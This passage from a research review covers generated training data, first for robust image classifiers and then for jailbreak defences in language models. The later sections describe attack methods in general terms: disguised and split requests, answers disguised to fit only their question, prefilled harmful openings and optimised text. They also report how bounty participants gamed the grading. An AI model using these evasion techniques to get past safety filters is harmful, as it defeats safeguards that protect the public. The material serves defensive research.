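Other researchers have used a diffusion model as the classifier and certified its robustness. One method adds noise to an image, removes the noise once for each possible class, and chooses the class whose reconstruction is closest to the original. Combining this with randomized smoothing gives a robustness guarantee. But the computation needed for each prediction grows with the number of classes, which makes the method impractical for ImageNet. Training on generated images adds no computation at prediction time, although randomized smoothing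 still has to classify many noisy copies of each image.

### Blur, noise and other common corruptions

Blur, random noise and other corruptions can degrade an image without any adversary. Researchers measure robustness to them by averaging a classifier's accuracy over a fixed set of corruptions. The standard test sets, CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and TinyImageNet-C, apply these corruptions to the ordinary test images.

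Generated images have had much less influence on corruption robustness. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) observed in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* that the leading RobustBench entries for adversarial robustness all used generated images, whereas those for corruption robustness used only rule-based augmentation. Rule-based augmentation alters training images with fixed operations, such as rotating them, changing their colours or mixing two together.

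The team trained a WRN-28-4 without adversarial attacks, using a million EDM images that Wang's group had published. They combined these with TrivialAugment, which applies a randomly chosen alteration to each image, and with style transfer. Style transfer uses a network to extract features from a picture, adjusts them to match the mean and spread of a painting's features, and converts them back into a picture. This mostly preserves the shapes but replaces the textures with the painting's.

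| Added to ordinary training | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.84% | 24.61% |
| Generated images | 51.96% | 33.74% |
| Style transfer | 62.27% | 34.82% |
| TrivialAugment | 65.87% | 39.4% |
| Style transfer and TrivialAugment | 70.1% | 44.41% |
| All three | 71.56% | 48.0% |

On CIFAR-100-C, generated images alone added 3.1 points, compared with 17 for TrivialAugment alone. Generated images added only 1.5 points when the other two methods were already in use. The gains on TinyImageNet are larger, but the generator had trained on ImageNet, so those gains again partly reflect outside data.

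The difference from adversarial robustness makes sense because adversarial training uses images altered by an attack, and generated images give the attack more to alter. Ordinary training on generated images adds clean images but no examples of blur or noise.

Style transfer also worked better on generated images than on original ones, even though it made their FID much worse. Applying it to every generated CIFAR-10 image raised the FID from 2.52 to 52.03. On CIFAR-100, with 70% of the training images generated, corruption robustness was best when half of the generated images were stylised, which raised their FID from 3.32 to 13.06. This is another case where FID is a poor guide to usefulness. Siedel and colleagues suggest that generated images have realistic shapes but slightly unrealistic textures, so replacing the textures removes a flaw. They didn't test this explanation directly.

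With longer training and a few extra alterations chosen for each dataset, the combined method reached 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C, 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C and 50.15% on TinyImageNet-C (50.86% in the paper's abstract). NoisyMix, the leading rule-based method, reached 92.8%, 72.78% and 41.31%. The first two margins are modest, especially since Siedel and colleagues generally reported the best of three runs. Style transfer also relies on a network trained on ImageNet, so the combined method uses another source of outside data.

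The team also found it difficult to choose how many generated images to use. They tuned the share of generated images on photographs held out from the classifier's training set, but the generator had already trained on those photographs. Its images therefore resembled the held-out photographs more closely than they resembled new ones, which made a high share of generated images look better than it was. Tuning the share reliably requires photographs that neither the generator nor the classifier has trained on.

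## Could the benchmark overstate the gains?

Most of the results so far come from the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs. A network's accuracy on them is a fair estimate of its accuracy on new photographs of the same kind, as long as nothing about the test photographs influenced its training. The known ways the test set could have leaked into training would have too small an effect to explain the gains on CIFAR-10. A more serious objection is that the usual comparisons leave out the computation needed to generate the images.

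### Are the generated images too much like the test set?

Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, argue that networks trained on huge generated sets "effectively train on near-duplicates of test instances". They compared images by their features rather than their pixels, so two images can count as very similar without being copies. They found that the generated sets were significantly more similar to the test set than the original training photographs were. The test images that gained most from generated data also had the highest similarity. Training on a small fraction of the generated images, such as the 1% most similar, could give about the same robustness as training on all of them. They call this an "Implicit Information Advantage" and conclude that current benchmarks may overestimate how well robustness generalises.

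The first finding is what one would expect from the size of the sets alone. If someone collected a million new real photographs from the same source as CIFAR-10, they would outnumber the 50,000 training photographs 20 to 1, so the nearest match to a test photograph would be a new one 20 times out of 21. A million images from a perfect generator would give the same result. When Gowal and colleagues compared equal numbers of images, DDPM's images were no closer to test photographs than to training photographs.

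Pan's team attributes the similarity to random generation on a very large scale, which "naturally produces" images like those in the test set. That explanation makes the advantage hard to call unfair. If the generator learned only from the training photographs, it has no information about which other photographs are in the test set. Its images resemble the test photographs because they resemble photographs of that kind in general, so they should help just as much with 10,000 new photographs of the same kind.

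Test images with close generated neighbours gain the most, which is also unsurprising. Nearly every learning method works better near its training examples, and generated images are added to supply more of those examples.

The 1% experiment is harder to interpret. Choosing images for their similarity to the test set gives the classifier information about the test set that the full collection didn't contain. A high score with images chosen this way shows that a few well-chosen images are enough for those 10,000 photographs. It doesn't show that the full collection had an unfair advantage, because a different 1% might work equally well for a different test set.

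How surprising the result is also depends on the size of the full set. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, half a million EDM images, chosen without reference to the test set, gave 83% of the gain that 50 million gave over the same 400 epochs. So 1% of a very large set can come close to the full set's gain without being especially similar to the test images. The same result with 1% of a million images, or 10,000, would be much more surprising, since even 50,000 EDM images added only 1.3 points.

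Another result from DeepMind counts against the idea that the test photographs are effectively in the training set. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on a million DDPM images and no photographs, then attacked it on 10,000 new DDPM images and on the real test set. Its robust accuracy was 5.74 points lower on the real photographs. If the generated training set had contained near-copies of most test photographs, robust accuracy on those photographs should have been at least as high as on the new generated images.

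The best test would be to score the same networks on new photographs. If the networks trained on generated images lost more accuracy than the others, the benchmark would be overstating their gains. Li ran a related test in *OODRobustBench*, scoring 706 robust models on shifted images and on attacks they had not trained against. Robustness fell severely, but models' scores under the new conditions rose roughly linearly with their scores on the standard benchmark. This suggests that progress on the leaderboard is mostly real, although a trend across 706 models could hide a small advantage for one group. The severe drop supports a weaker version of Pan's complaint, that a high score on CIFAR-10 is a poor guide to absolute robustness on other kinds of pictures.

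### Copies and near-duplicates

Generators sometimes reproduce their training photographs. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues measured this in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). Distance alone is a poor test for copying, because a plain picture, such as a small plane in a blue sky, is close to many others. The team therefore compared each generated image's distance to one training photograph with its distance to others nearby:

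ℓ(x̂, x) = ‖x̂ − x‖₂ / ( α · average of ‖x̂ − y‖₂ )

Here x̂ is the generated image, x is the training photograph, the average is over the n training photographs y nearest to x̂, and α is a constant the researchers choose. A low value means x̂ is much closer to x than to similar photographs, so x̂ is probably a copy of x.

According to *Quantifying the Ease of Reproducing Training Data in Unconditional Diffusion Models* (2025), Carlini's team generated about a million images with 16 diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 and found copies of 1,280 training photographs, or 2.6% of the training set. Different models tended to copy the same photographs, so something about those photographs seems to make them easy to memorise. The team also found copies among a million images from a public DDPM model and among images from several public GANs.

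A generated image that copies a training photograph could inflate the score only if that photograph has a near-duplicate in the test set. Otherwise, the copy gives the classifier no information about the test set, and it should make the generated data less useful because the classifier already trains on the original.

*Do We Train on Test Data?* (Barz and Denzler, 2019) reports that 3.3% of CIFAR-10's test images have a near-duplicate in the training set, and mentions another team's count of 8%. But a network trained without generated images sees the same training photographs, so it gets the same advantage from these duplicates.

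A rough calculation limits how much of the gain these duplicates could explain. Suppose that generated images let a network classify every duplicated test image correctly under attack, while the baseline did no better on those than on the rest. The baseline's robust accuracy is 54.4%, so this would add 1.5 points if 3.3% of the test images are duplicates, and 3.6 points if 8% are. Both figures are less than half of the nine points that Wang's team gained with a million images.

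The true effect of near-duplicates is probably far smaller, and they may even reduce the measured gain. As Wang's team added more generated images, accuracy under attack fell on the training photographs and rose on the test photographs. A test image that nearly duplicates a training photograph should behave more like the training photographs, so duplicates probably favour the baseline. Results on CIFAR-100 also suggest this. Barz and Denzler found near-duplicates for 10% of its test images, three times the share in CIFAR-10, yet DeepMind's gain from a million DDPM images with a WRN-70-16 was only about half as large on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10.

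Researchers can also remove the duplicates and score the networks again. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), a study of image networks pretrained on very large collections, reports that this barely changed the results. However, the study measured ordinary accuracy rather than accuracy under attack, and adversarial training relies more on memorising its training images than ordinary training does.

The real photographs that researchers used before generated ones had a more direct problem, because they came from Tiny Images, which was also the source of CIFAR-10's test images. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) describes a search of the collection that removed 24,000 duplicates of CIFAR-10 test images and 60,000 of CIFAR-100's. Carmon and colleagues had also filtered out images close to the test set, but the results of such filters depend on how similar two images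 must be to count as near-duplicates. Under one earlier definition, nearly 14 million pictures in Tiny Images were near-duplicates of 10,000 test images. Most of those can't be duplicates in any useful sense, which is a reason for caution about the term in Pan's argument as well.

### Labellers, checkpoints and tuning

Information about the test set could also have reached the classifier through the other networks involved. Sehwag and colleagues labelled their images with LaNet, which is 99.0% accurate on the CIFAR-10 test set. LaNet was trained only on the training photographs, but an automated search chose its architecture. If that search or earlier work on such designs used test results, some of LaNet's accuracy may come from tuning to the test set.

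LaNet's higher accuracy as a labeller can't matter much. In DeepMind's experiment with a deliberately bad labeller, raising the labeller's accuracy from 74.47% to 95.68% added 2.6 points of robust accuracy to a WRN-28-10. At that rate, going from 95.68% to LaNet's 99.0% would add about 0.4 points, even if all the extra accuracy were genuine. Wang's largest gains came from class-conditional images, which needed no labeller.

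Downloaded generators raise a similar concern. DeepMind used public checkpoints (saved copies of trained models) for DDPM, StyleGAN2 and VDVAE, and Princeton also used public models. Even if a model's creators trained it only on the training photographs, they may have used the test set to choose which version to keep. Carlini's team did this with its CIFAR-10 GANs, keeping the version of each that had the best FID on the test set. But choosing one of a thousand versions conveys at most ten bits of information about the test set, far too little to describe even one photograph.

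Tuning the classifier is a more likely source of bias. The Princeton team tried ten values for the share of real data and kept the best, and its paper defines both clean and robust accuracy as accuracy on test images. With 10,000 test photographs and a robust accuracy of about 56%, the standard error is half a percentage point. The best of ten equally good networks would then score about 0.8 points too high if their errors were independent. The real bias should be smaller, because all ten networks were tested on the same photographs and would mostly classify the same ones correctly. DeepMind also chose the best share for each generator from curves of test accuracy.

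DeepMind made its other choices, including which of two networks was better, using held-out validation images. The two networks differed by only about 0.12 points on the test set, so that choice can't have inflated the results much.

Researchers across the field have also been tuning their methods on this test set for years. This may inflate every score on the leaderboard, but it affects the difference between two networks much less, because they tuned the baselines on the same photographs.

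### What the images cost

Papers often compare networks trained for the same number of epochs. This keeps the compute used to train the classifier equal but leaves out the compute used to make the images.

Princeton researchers generated a million CIFAR-10 images in 23.8 hours on four RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards. Each card can do about 13 trillion operations per second, so the job took at most 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, and probably fewer because cards rarely reach their rated speed. Training a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations by the formula of Bartoldson and colleagues. Generating the images can therefore add up to three quarters to the computation needed for the first classifier trained on them. Labelling adds very little, since each image goes through the labeller once but through DDPM 250 times.

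For larger sets, sampling can take more computation than training. At Princeton's speed, generating DeepMind's 100 million images would have taken 99 days on the same four cards, or up to 4.6 × 10²⁰ operations. Training the WRN-70-16 on them took about 2 × 10²⁰. EDM needs much less computation for sampling because it takes only about 20 steps per image. If each step took as long as one of DDPM's, EDM would generate a million images in roughly two hours on Princeton's cards.

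None of the main comparisons holds total computation fixed, but DeepMind's published results allow a rough comparison that takes computation into account. A WRN-28-10 trained for 800 epochs with a million DDPM images reached 60.73% robust accuracy. Training the model and sampling the images would have taken up to 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations in total, at Princeton's sampling speed. A WRN-70-16 trained for 400 epochs with CutMix and no generated images reached 60.07%, and its training took about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

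The smaller network was therefore at least as robust with less than half the computation, even counting the sampling of images. This comparison leaves out training the generator, which would have to take more than 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations to reverse the result. Using the sampling computation to train the small network longer on the photographs alone would have made it overfit.

### Could the attacks be too weak?

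A weak attack can make a model's robust accuracy look higher than it is. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses AutoAttack as its leaderboard's standard attack because AutoAttack had given lower robust accuracies than almost all those that earlier papers reported for their own defences. It also invites researchers to submit results from adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence, especially where AutoAttack warns that its own figure may be too high. These results matter because people who know the standard attack can end up designing defences that happen to resist it.

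Training on generated images gives less cause for concern than most defences, because the finished classifier is an ordinary network.

Gowal and colleagues checked for hidden gradients by running AutoAttack's four attacks one after another. The first three follow the network's gradients. Two of these are versions of PGD, and the third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth attack, Square, doesn't use gradients. It makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help the attack. The last column of the table gives the result of DeepMind's own combination of attacks, which replaces FAB and Square with a longer gradient attack that targets each wrong class in turn.

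| Network | DDPM images | After the first attack | After two | After all four | DeepMind's combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 63.53% | 60.73% | 60.73% | 60.73% |
| WRN-70-16 | 1 million | 65.95% | 63.62% | 63.62% | 63.58% |
| ResNet-18 | 100 million | 60.85% | 58.63% | 58.63% | 58.50% |
| WRN-28-10 | 100 million | 65.65% | 63.44% | 63.44% | 63.38% |
| WRN-70-16 | 100 million | 68.46% | 66.13% | 66.11% | 66.11% or just below |

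Square, an attack that doesn't use gradients, found no further errors in any of the five networks. It should have found some if the gradients had been misleading. DeepMind's combination lowered the figures by at most 0.13 points, although on CIFAR-100 it was about 0.4 points weaker than AutoAttack.

Stronger attacks can still noticeably lower some leaderboard scores. The MeanSparse network lost about two points under one, but it filters internal signals in a way that can interfere with an attack's gradients. The gains from generated images would be an illusion only if AutoAttack missed many more harmful perturbations in networks trained on those images than in the baselines. Princeton's certified results make that unlikely, because generated images raised certified accuracy by 7.6 points in a test that involves no attack, though that test covered only much smaller perturbations.

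Some errors in the benchmark also make networks look worse than they are. For example, some of the attacked images in Bartoldson and colleagues' human study no longer matched their labels.

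## How is generated data used to make language models resist misuse?

Language models such as Claude and GPT-5 write text in response to requests. Developers train them to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help making a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is a way of wording or disguising a request so that the model answers it anyway. A universal jailbreak works on most of the forbidden questions in a subject, so using one is almost like using a model with no safeguards.

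Developers use generated data to train two kinds of defence against jailbreaks. The first is a filter, a separate classifier that blocks harmful requests and answers, which is trained on text labelled harmful or harmless. The second is the model itself, which is trained to refuse using requests paired with the answers it should give. Both need many examples of attacks and of harmless requests that look like attacks, and language models can write these far faster than people can.

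### From one attack to a thousand

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) studied how well a developer could block a new type of jailbreak after seeing only a few examples of it. For each of six types of attack, the team gave examples to an open language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and prompted it to summarise the strategy and then write a similar attack with a different harmful goal. They collected 1,000 variants of each type this way. They then fine-tuned an existing filter, Llama Guard 2, using the variants as examples of attacks and requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, as harmless examples.

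With one observed example of each attack type, the success rate of new attacks of the same types fell by a factor of more than 240, and the success rate of altered versions fell by a factor of more than 15. The team adjusted the filter's threshold to keep its refusal rate about the same, so the improvement didn't come from blocking more requests overall.

Increasing the number of variants from zero to 1,000 of each type reduced the average attack success rate across both tests from 12% to about 1.3%. When there were fewer than 1,000, the team repeated the examples it had until the training set was the same size, so the improvement comes from having more distinct examples and not from more training.

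The strength of the generating model mattered less. Among generators of 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, the strongest cut attack success by about 40% compared with the weakest, though not every increase in strength helped. Four other defences that used the same variants, including one that searches the text for telltale patterns, gained little from a stronger generator.

The larger of the two headline factors is less impressive than it looks, because the same software produced both the observed attacks and the new ones of the same type. The factor of 15 is a better guide to how the defence would perform against a real attacker, although the team designed those alterations too. Peng's team acknowledged that attackers who know how the defence works may be able to design new strategies to evade it.

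### Writing the rules first

Anthropic, which develops Claude, built filters without needing to observe an attack first. The method, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), starts from a written list of forbidden and permitted content, called a constitution. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden content covers obtaining, producing and spreading certain toxic chemicals. The permitted content includes school chemistry, cooking and common medicines. It also includes harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as how to run a phishing scam, because this filter covers only chemical weapons.

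The team gave the list to a "helpful-only" model, a version of Claude not trained to refuse harmful requests. It wrote requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any refusals. The team then multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, and disguising them with known jailbreak techniques, often several at once.

The constitution also determines the labels. Text written for a forbidden category is labeled harmful, much as a generated image is labeled with the class requested from the generator. The team added a pool of ordinary harmless requests and answers from contractors, not from Claude's users. Anthropic withheld some details of the method for security reasons.

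The system has an input filter, which checks the request, and an output filter, which checks the answer as the model writes it. After every token (a word or part of a word), the output filter estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

### What the filters stopped and what they cost

Anthropic first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with up to $15,000 offered for a universal jailbreak. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail as an unguarded model's answer. About 183 people actively participated, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. In the best reports, participants mostly exploited the grading,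 either by rewording a question until it was nearly innocent or by getting very long answers that scored points through volume.

This prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a usable product. For an improved version, Sharma and colleagues wrote a much longer list of harmless categories, generated more data, used more kinds of disguise and reset the thresholds. They tested it on attacks that combined known jailbreak techniques, including 5,681 attempts with disguises absent from the training data. The filters reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to less than 5%.

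The improved filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The misuse test judged complete answers, but a filter that stops an answer partway may already have let harmful information through. When the team cut the blocked answers off where the filter would have stopped them, only 1.17% of attempts had produced harmful information.

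The average refusal rate understates how often people who ask about chemistry are refused. The filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a standard set of exam questions, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder set. On chemistry questions from ordinary users, Claude itself refused 3.6%, and the filters blocked another 3.4%. At the same level of robustness, larger filters generally wrongly flagged fewer exam questions.

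The team also compared the defences on a random sample of prompts from the human test, using the prototype's filters.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | about 16% |
| Model trained to refuse | about 14% |
| The same model with the input filter | 2% |
| The same model with both filters | 0.5% |

The first figure is low because many people had toned down their questions to get past the safeguards, which left little for refusal training to catch. The filters still stopped most of what remained.

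### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) described two weaknesses in this design. An attacker could split a request into scattered, harmless-looking pieces that the input filter missed. An attacker could also have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question, which the output filter did not check. The paper's remedy was a single filter that checks the question and answer together.

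The table compares four systems that the team tested with human attackers. A high-risk attack is one that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. The cost is relative to the older design.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Refusals in real traffic | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
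| One filter reading question and answer | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| A cheap filter, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| A probe, then a filter combined with it | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The first row weakens the headline result of 2025. Once the older design refused few enough requests to be practical, people found four jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours each. The prototype's record was probably perfect in large part because it refused so many requests, although the questions and the guarded model also differed.

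Anthropic tested the last system for an estimated 1,736 hours, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. This is encouraging, but the counts of high-risk attacks are small. If the system had been no better than the older design, testers would have been expected to find about four high-risk attacks in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. A prize programme can also miss attacks. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but expert attackers outside it found one using substantial effort and automated tools.

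Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05%, a modest improvement on the 0.073% they measured for the older design in their own tests. This comparison is fairer than the one they make with the 0.38% from 2025. The reduction in computation is far larger than the reduction in refusals.

Screening every exchange with a lightweight filter first, together with newer models and more efficient software, reduced the compute required from 150 to 28. Replacing the lightweight filter with a linear probe reduced it to 3.5. The probe is a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already computes while writing its answer, so it needs almost no extra compute. It produces a score after every token, and in live traffic it passed only 5.5% of exchanges on to the more compute-intensive filter.

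Training the probe raises a difficulty with the labels. Each label applies to a whole exchange, but a dangerous exchange may begin harmlessly, and a probe that learned to flag the harmless beginning would raise constant false alarms. The team therefore used the loss

loss = Σ over t of w_t · BCE( y, σ(z_t) ), with w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ over s of exp(z_s/τ)

where z_t is the score at token t, averaged over the latest 16 tokens. The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, σ turns a score into a probability, BCE is the usual loss for yes-or-no classification, and τ is a constant that the team set to 1. The weights w_t concentrate on the highest scores. A token with a score of 3 gets about 1,100 times the weight of one with a score of −4. In a harmful exchange, a low score on the innocent opening therefore costs almost nothing. In a harmless one, nearly all the weight falls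 on the worst false alarm.

All these filters were trained on the type of generated data that Anthropic used in 2025. The progress since then came mainly from changes to the filters' inputs, how the team combined the filters, and newer underlying models, so it provides little evidence about whether better data would help.

### How much generated data does a filter need?

In the 2025 study, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned filters on subsets of their training set and found that larger subsets made the filters substantially more robust. In an experiment with only a quarter of the training text, using more kinds of disguise generally helped too. For the probe in the 2026 system, however, Cunningham and colleagues saw no improvement from using more than about a quarter of the data. A likely reason is that a probe is a single weighted sum, with far less capacity than a fine-tuned language model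 to use the extra examples.

Harmless examples were as important as attacks. When the 2025 team removed the data generated from the permitted part of the constitution, but kept the pool of ordinary requests, robustness dropped sharply. Including the generated harmless data improved robustness by over 40%. Harmless examples help because the team set the thresholds to keep wrong refusals below a fixed limit. A filter that can't distinguish school chemistry from weapons chemistry gives both high scores, so the team has to raise the threshold, and more attacks score below it.

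According to the same team, training on low-quality generated attacks may make a filter worse. The team left all the data from its automated attack generator out of its improved filters because the supposedly harmless examples were too close to forbidden content.

Other filters have needed surprisingly little training data. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) tested a filter that writes out its reasoning. After 50 epochs of training on the same 500 examples, each with reasoning attached, it came within 3% of a filter trained on the full set. A filter may learn more from an example with an explanation than from one with only a label.

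Developers still try to make the generated data varied. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a filter for AI agents, was trained on data that 74 open language models wrote in pairs, each with a risky request and a harmless one that resembles it. Like Anthropic's list of permitted content, the pairs are meant to teach the filter to tell risky requests from harmless ones.

### Teaching the model to refuse

Anthropic turned to filters partly because fine-tuning models on successful attacks had given disappointing results. In preliminary experiments by Sharma and colleagues, what the models learned didn't reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to computer code. Researchers elsewhere had obtained better results with larger and more varied sets of generated examples.

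The largest open set came from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), by a team at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and other institutions. The team started with about 17,000 prompts from real conversations in which users had tried to jailbreak chatbots. GPT-4 extracted 105,000 uses of jailbreak tactics from these prompts, and the team grouped them into 5,700 distinct tactics.

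It then generated 262,000 requests of four kinds, each with an answer. GPT-4 wrote 50,050 plainly harmful requests and 50,050 harmless ones that sound suspicious, such as how to kill bacteria in raw fish. GPT-4 and a smaller model, Mixtral, rewrote the harmful requests as jailbreaks, applying two to seven tactics at a time, and rewrote the harmless ones as innocent requests that look like jailbreaks. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, refusing the harmful requests and replying normally to the rest. A jailbreak got the same refusal as the plain request it was based on. The team knew which kind of request it had asked for, so it didn't need a separate labeller. Two filters removed jailbreaks that had drifted off topic or lost their harmful intent.

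The team tested the data by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 200,000 of the safety examples, split equally among the four kinds, and 300,000 general examples from which it had removed the refusals. It also trained models on only some of the four kinds.

| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests answered | Generated jailbreaks that worked | Human-written jailbreaks that worked | Harmless look-alikes refused |
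|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Plain requests only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Disguised requests only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Harmful requests only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |

Training the model to refuse plainly harmful requests protected it only slightly against disguised ones. When trained without harmless examples, the model refused more than half of the innocent requests that looked like jailbreaks. The generated jailbreaks in the test came from the same process as the training data, so the 1.7% makes the model look too robust. The figure for human-written jailbreaks better indicates how it would do against attacks from other sources. The model's other abilities hardly suffered. It did slightly worse on one test of general helpfulness and better on another.

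A model trained on existing public safety data, much of it collected from people, still answered 66% of plain harmful requests. The team suspects that the problem was the answers in that data, because the datasets record which of two answers people preferred, and when both are bad, the preferred one is still a poor example to train on. The result therefore doesn't show that generated requests are better than human ones.

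The team also varied the number of safety examples from 2,000 to 60,000, alongside 150,000 general ones. Each model's score was the average of how often it resisted harmful requests and how often it answered harmless ones. The first 2,000 safety examples improved the score greatly, but raising it above 95% took up to 60,000, including both plain and disguised requests.

### Recovering from a bad start

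A much smaller set can work if it targets a specific weakness. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) showed that refusal training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. The safety-trained Llama 2 began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96% of its answers to harmful instructions. The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 69% of the same instructions, but to only 2% when the researchers started its answer with an apology and a refusal. Refusal therefore depends mostly on the opening words, and an attacker who gets the model past them meets little further resistance.

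Ordinary training data can't fix this, since nobody naturally writes an answer that begins with dangerous instructions and then breaks off to refuse. The team made such examples artificially. Each one has a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r. Half the time k is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The model π with parameters θ learns from

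min over θ of α · E[ −log π( r | x, first k tokens of h ) ] + (1 − α) · E[ −log π( y′ | x′ ) ]

The first term rewards the model for refusing even after a harmful beginning. The second keeps the model's ordinary behaviour from changing by training it on harmless requests, x′, paired with the original model's answers, y′. The team used only 256 harmful requests and set α to 0.2, which gave the safety examples a fifth of the weight in the loss.

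| Attack | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker writes the first 5 tokens of the answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Attacker writes the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimised text added to the request, first test set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| The same attack, second test set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed settings for choosing words, first test set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| The same attack, third test set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

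The model's score for general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training protected the model well against the attack that the examples imitate, but less well against optimised text, which still worked nearly one time in five. Anyone able to fine-tune the model on harmful examples could still undo the training. Half of the added safety examples were plain refusals, so comparing the model with the original doesn't separate their effect from that of the recovery examples.

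So few examples may have been enough partly because the model already detects the problem. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that as a harmful answer gets longer, a simple probe can detect the harm more clearly from the model's internal state. The signal is strongest if the researchers insert the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn. Training may therefore only have to connect this signal to a refusal. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) describes another approach, which gives the model a special token that discards everything it has written so far and restarts the answer.

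### Does more or more varied data make refusals better?

Recent studies have found different benefits from adding more safety data. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on increasing amounts of data that paired a preferred safe answer with a worse one. More examples made every model safer, and the full set generally lowered attack success by 10% to 30%. But in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), training on a quarter to a half of the available attacks usually worked about as well as training on all of them. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so this result may not apply to other designs. The two studies also used different data and training methods. The benefit of more data may level off in the same way in both, with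 each study covering a different part of the curve.

Repetitive refusals may limit how much generated data helps. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) argues that more diverse requests may achieve little while nearly every answer repeats the same few phrases, and that researchers should change the training objective instead. The 2025 study of Llama and Qwen models raises the same concern, and adds that the number of fundamentally different dangerous requests is limited.

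*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) split refusals into two parts, the statement that the model won't help and the reason why. Models trained only on the reasons refused fewer harmless requests than models trained only on the statements or on both parts. This was true with 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 safety examples, so within that range the content of the answers affected refusals of harmless requests more than the number of answers did.

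OpenAI has also moved away from plain refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compared two models that received the same amount of safety training and differed only in whether it taught them to refuse or to give an answer that stays safe. OpenAI trained o3 with the refusal approach and GPT-5 Thinking with the safe-answer approach.

The choice of harmless examples can matter far more than their number. A model trained on harmful requests may learn to refuse whenever it meets certain words, such as "inject" or "drop", which are also normal in questions about databases. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracted such triggers from the harmful training data and generated 248 harmless requests containing them. Models trained with these requests wrongly refused much less often than models trained with about 22,000 general-purpose requests from the public Alpaca set. General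 requests rarely contain the triggers, so they can't teach the model that the words are harmless.

There is less evidence on where the data should come from. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) compared models fine-tuned on text written by people, by one language model or by several, and then attacked them with jailbreaks. More varied sources reduced the risk of harmful answers from small Llama models but increased it for a 70-billion-parameter Llama. A larger model may learn more from varied text, including how to answer harmful questions competently. Whatever the reason, adding more generators doesn't reliably make a model safer.

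## Which lessons from image classifiers carry over to language models?

Few language-model safety papers trace their use of generated data to the image results of 2021 to 2023, though one defence from 2026 does so explicitly. For the others, the link to the image work is an analogy, so the lessons from images carry over only as far as evidence from language models supports them.

### The documented link

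The exception is *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026). It cites Schmidt and colleagues' finding that robust learning needs more samples as one reason why existing safety training generalises badly. It also cites the EDM results of Wang and colleagues as a success with generated data, and suggests trying similar sampling for text. It describes Wang's generator as unconditional, although the best results came from class-conditional images. The image work supplied a precedent and part of the argument, but the technique for writing prompts comes from a 2025 paper on language models by Lüdke and colleagues.

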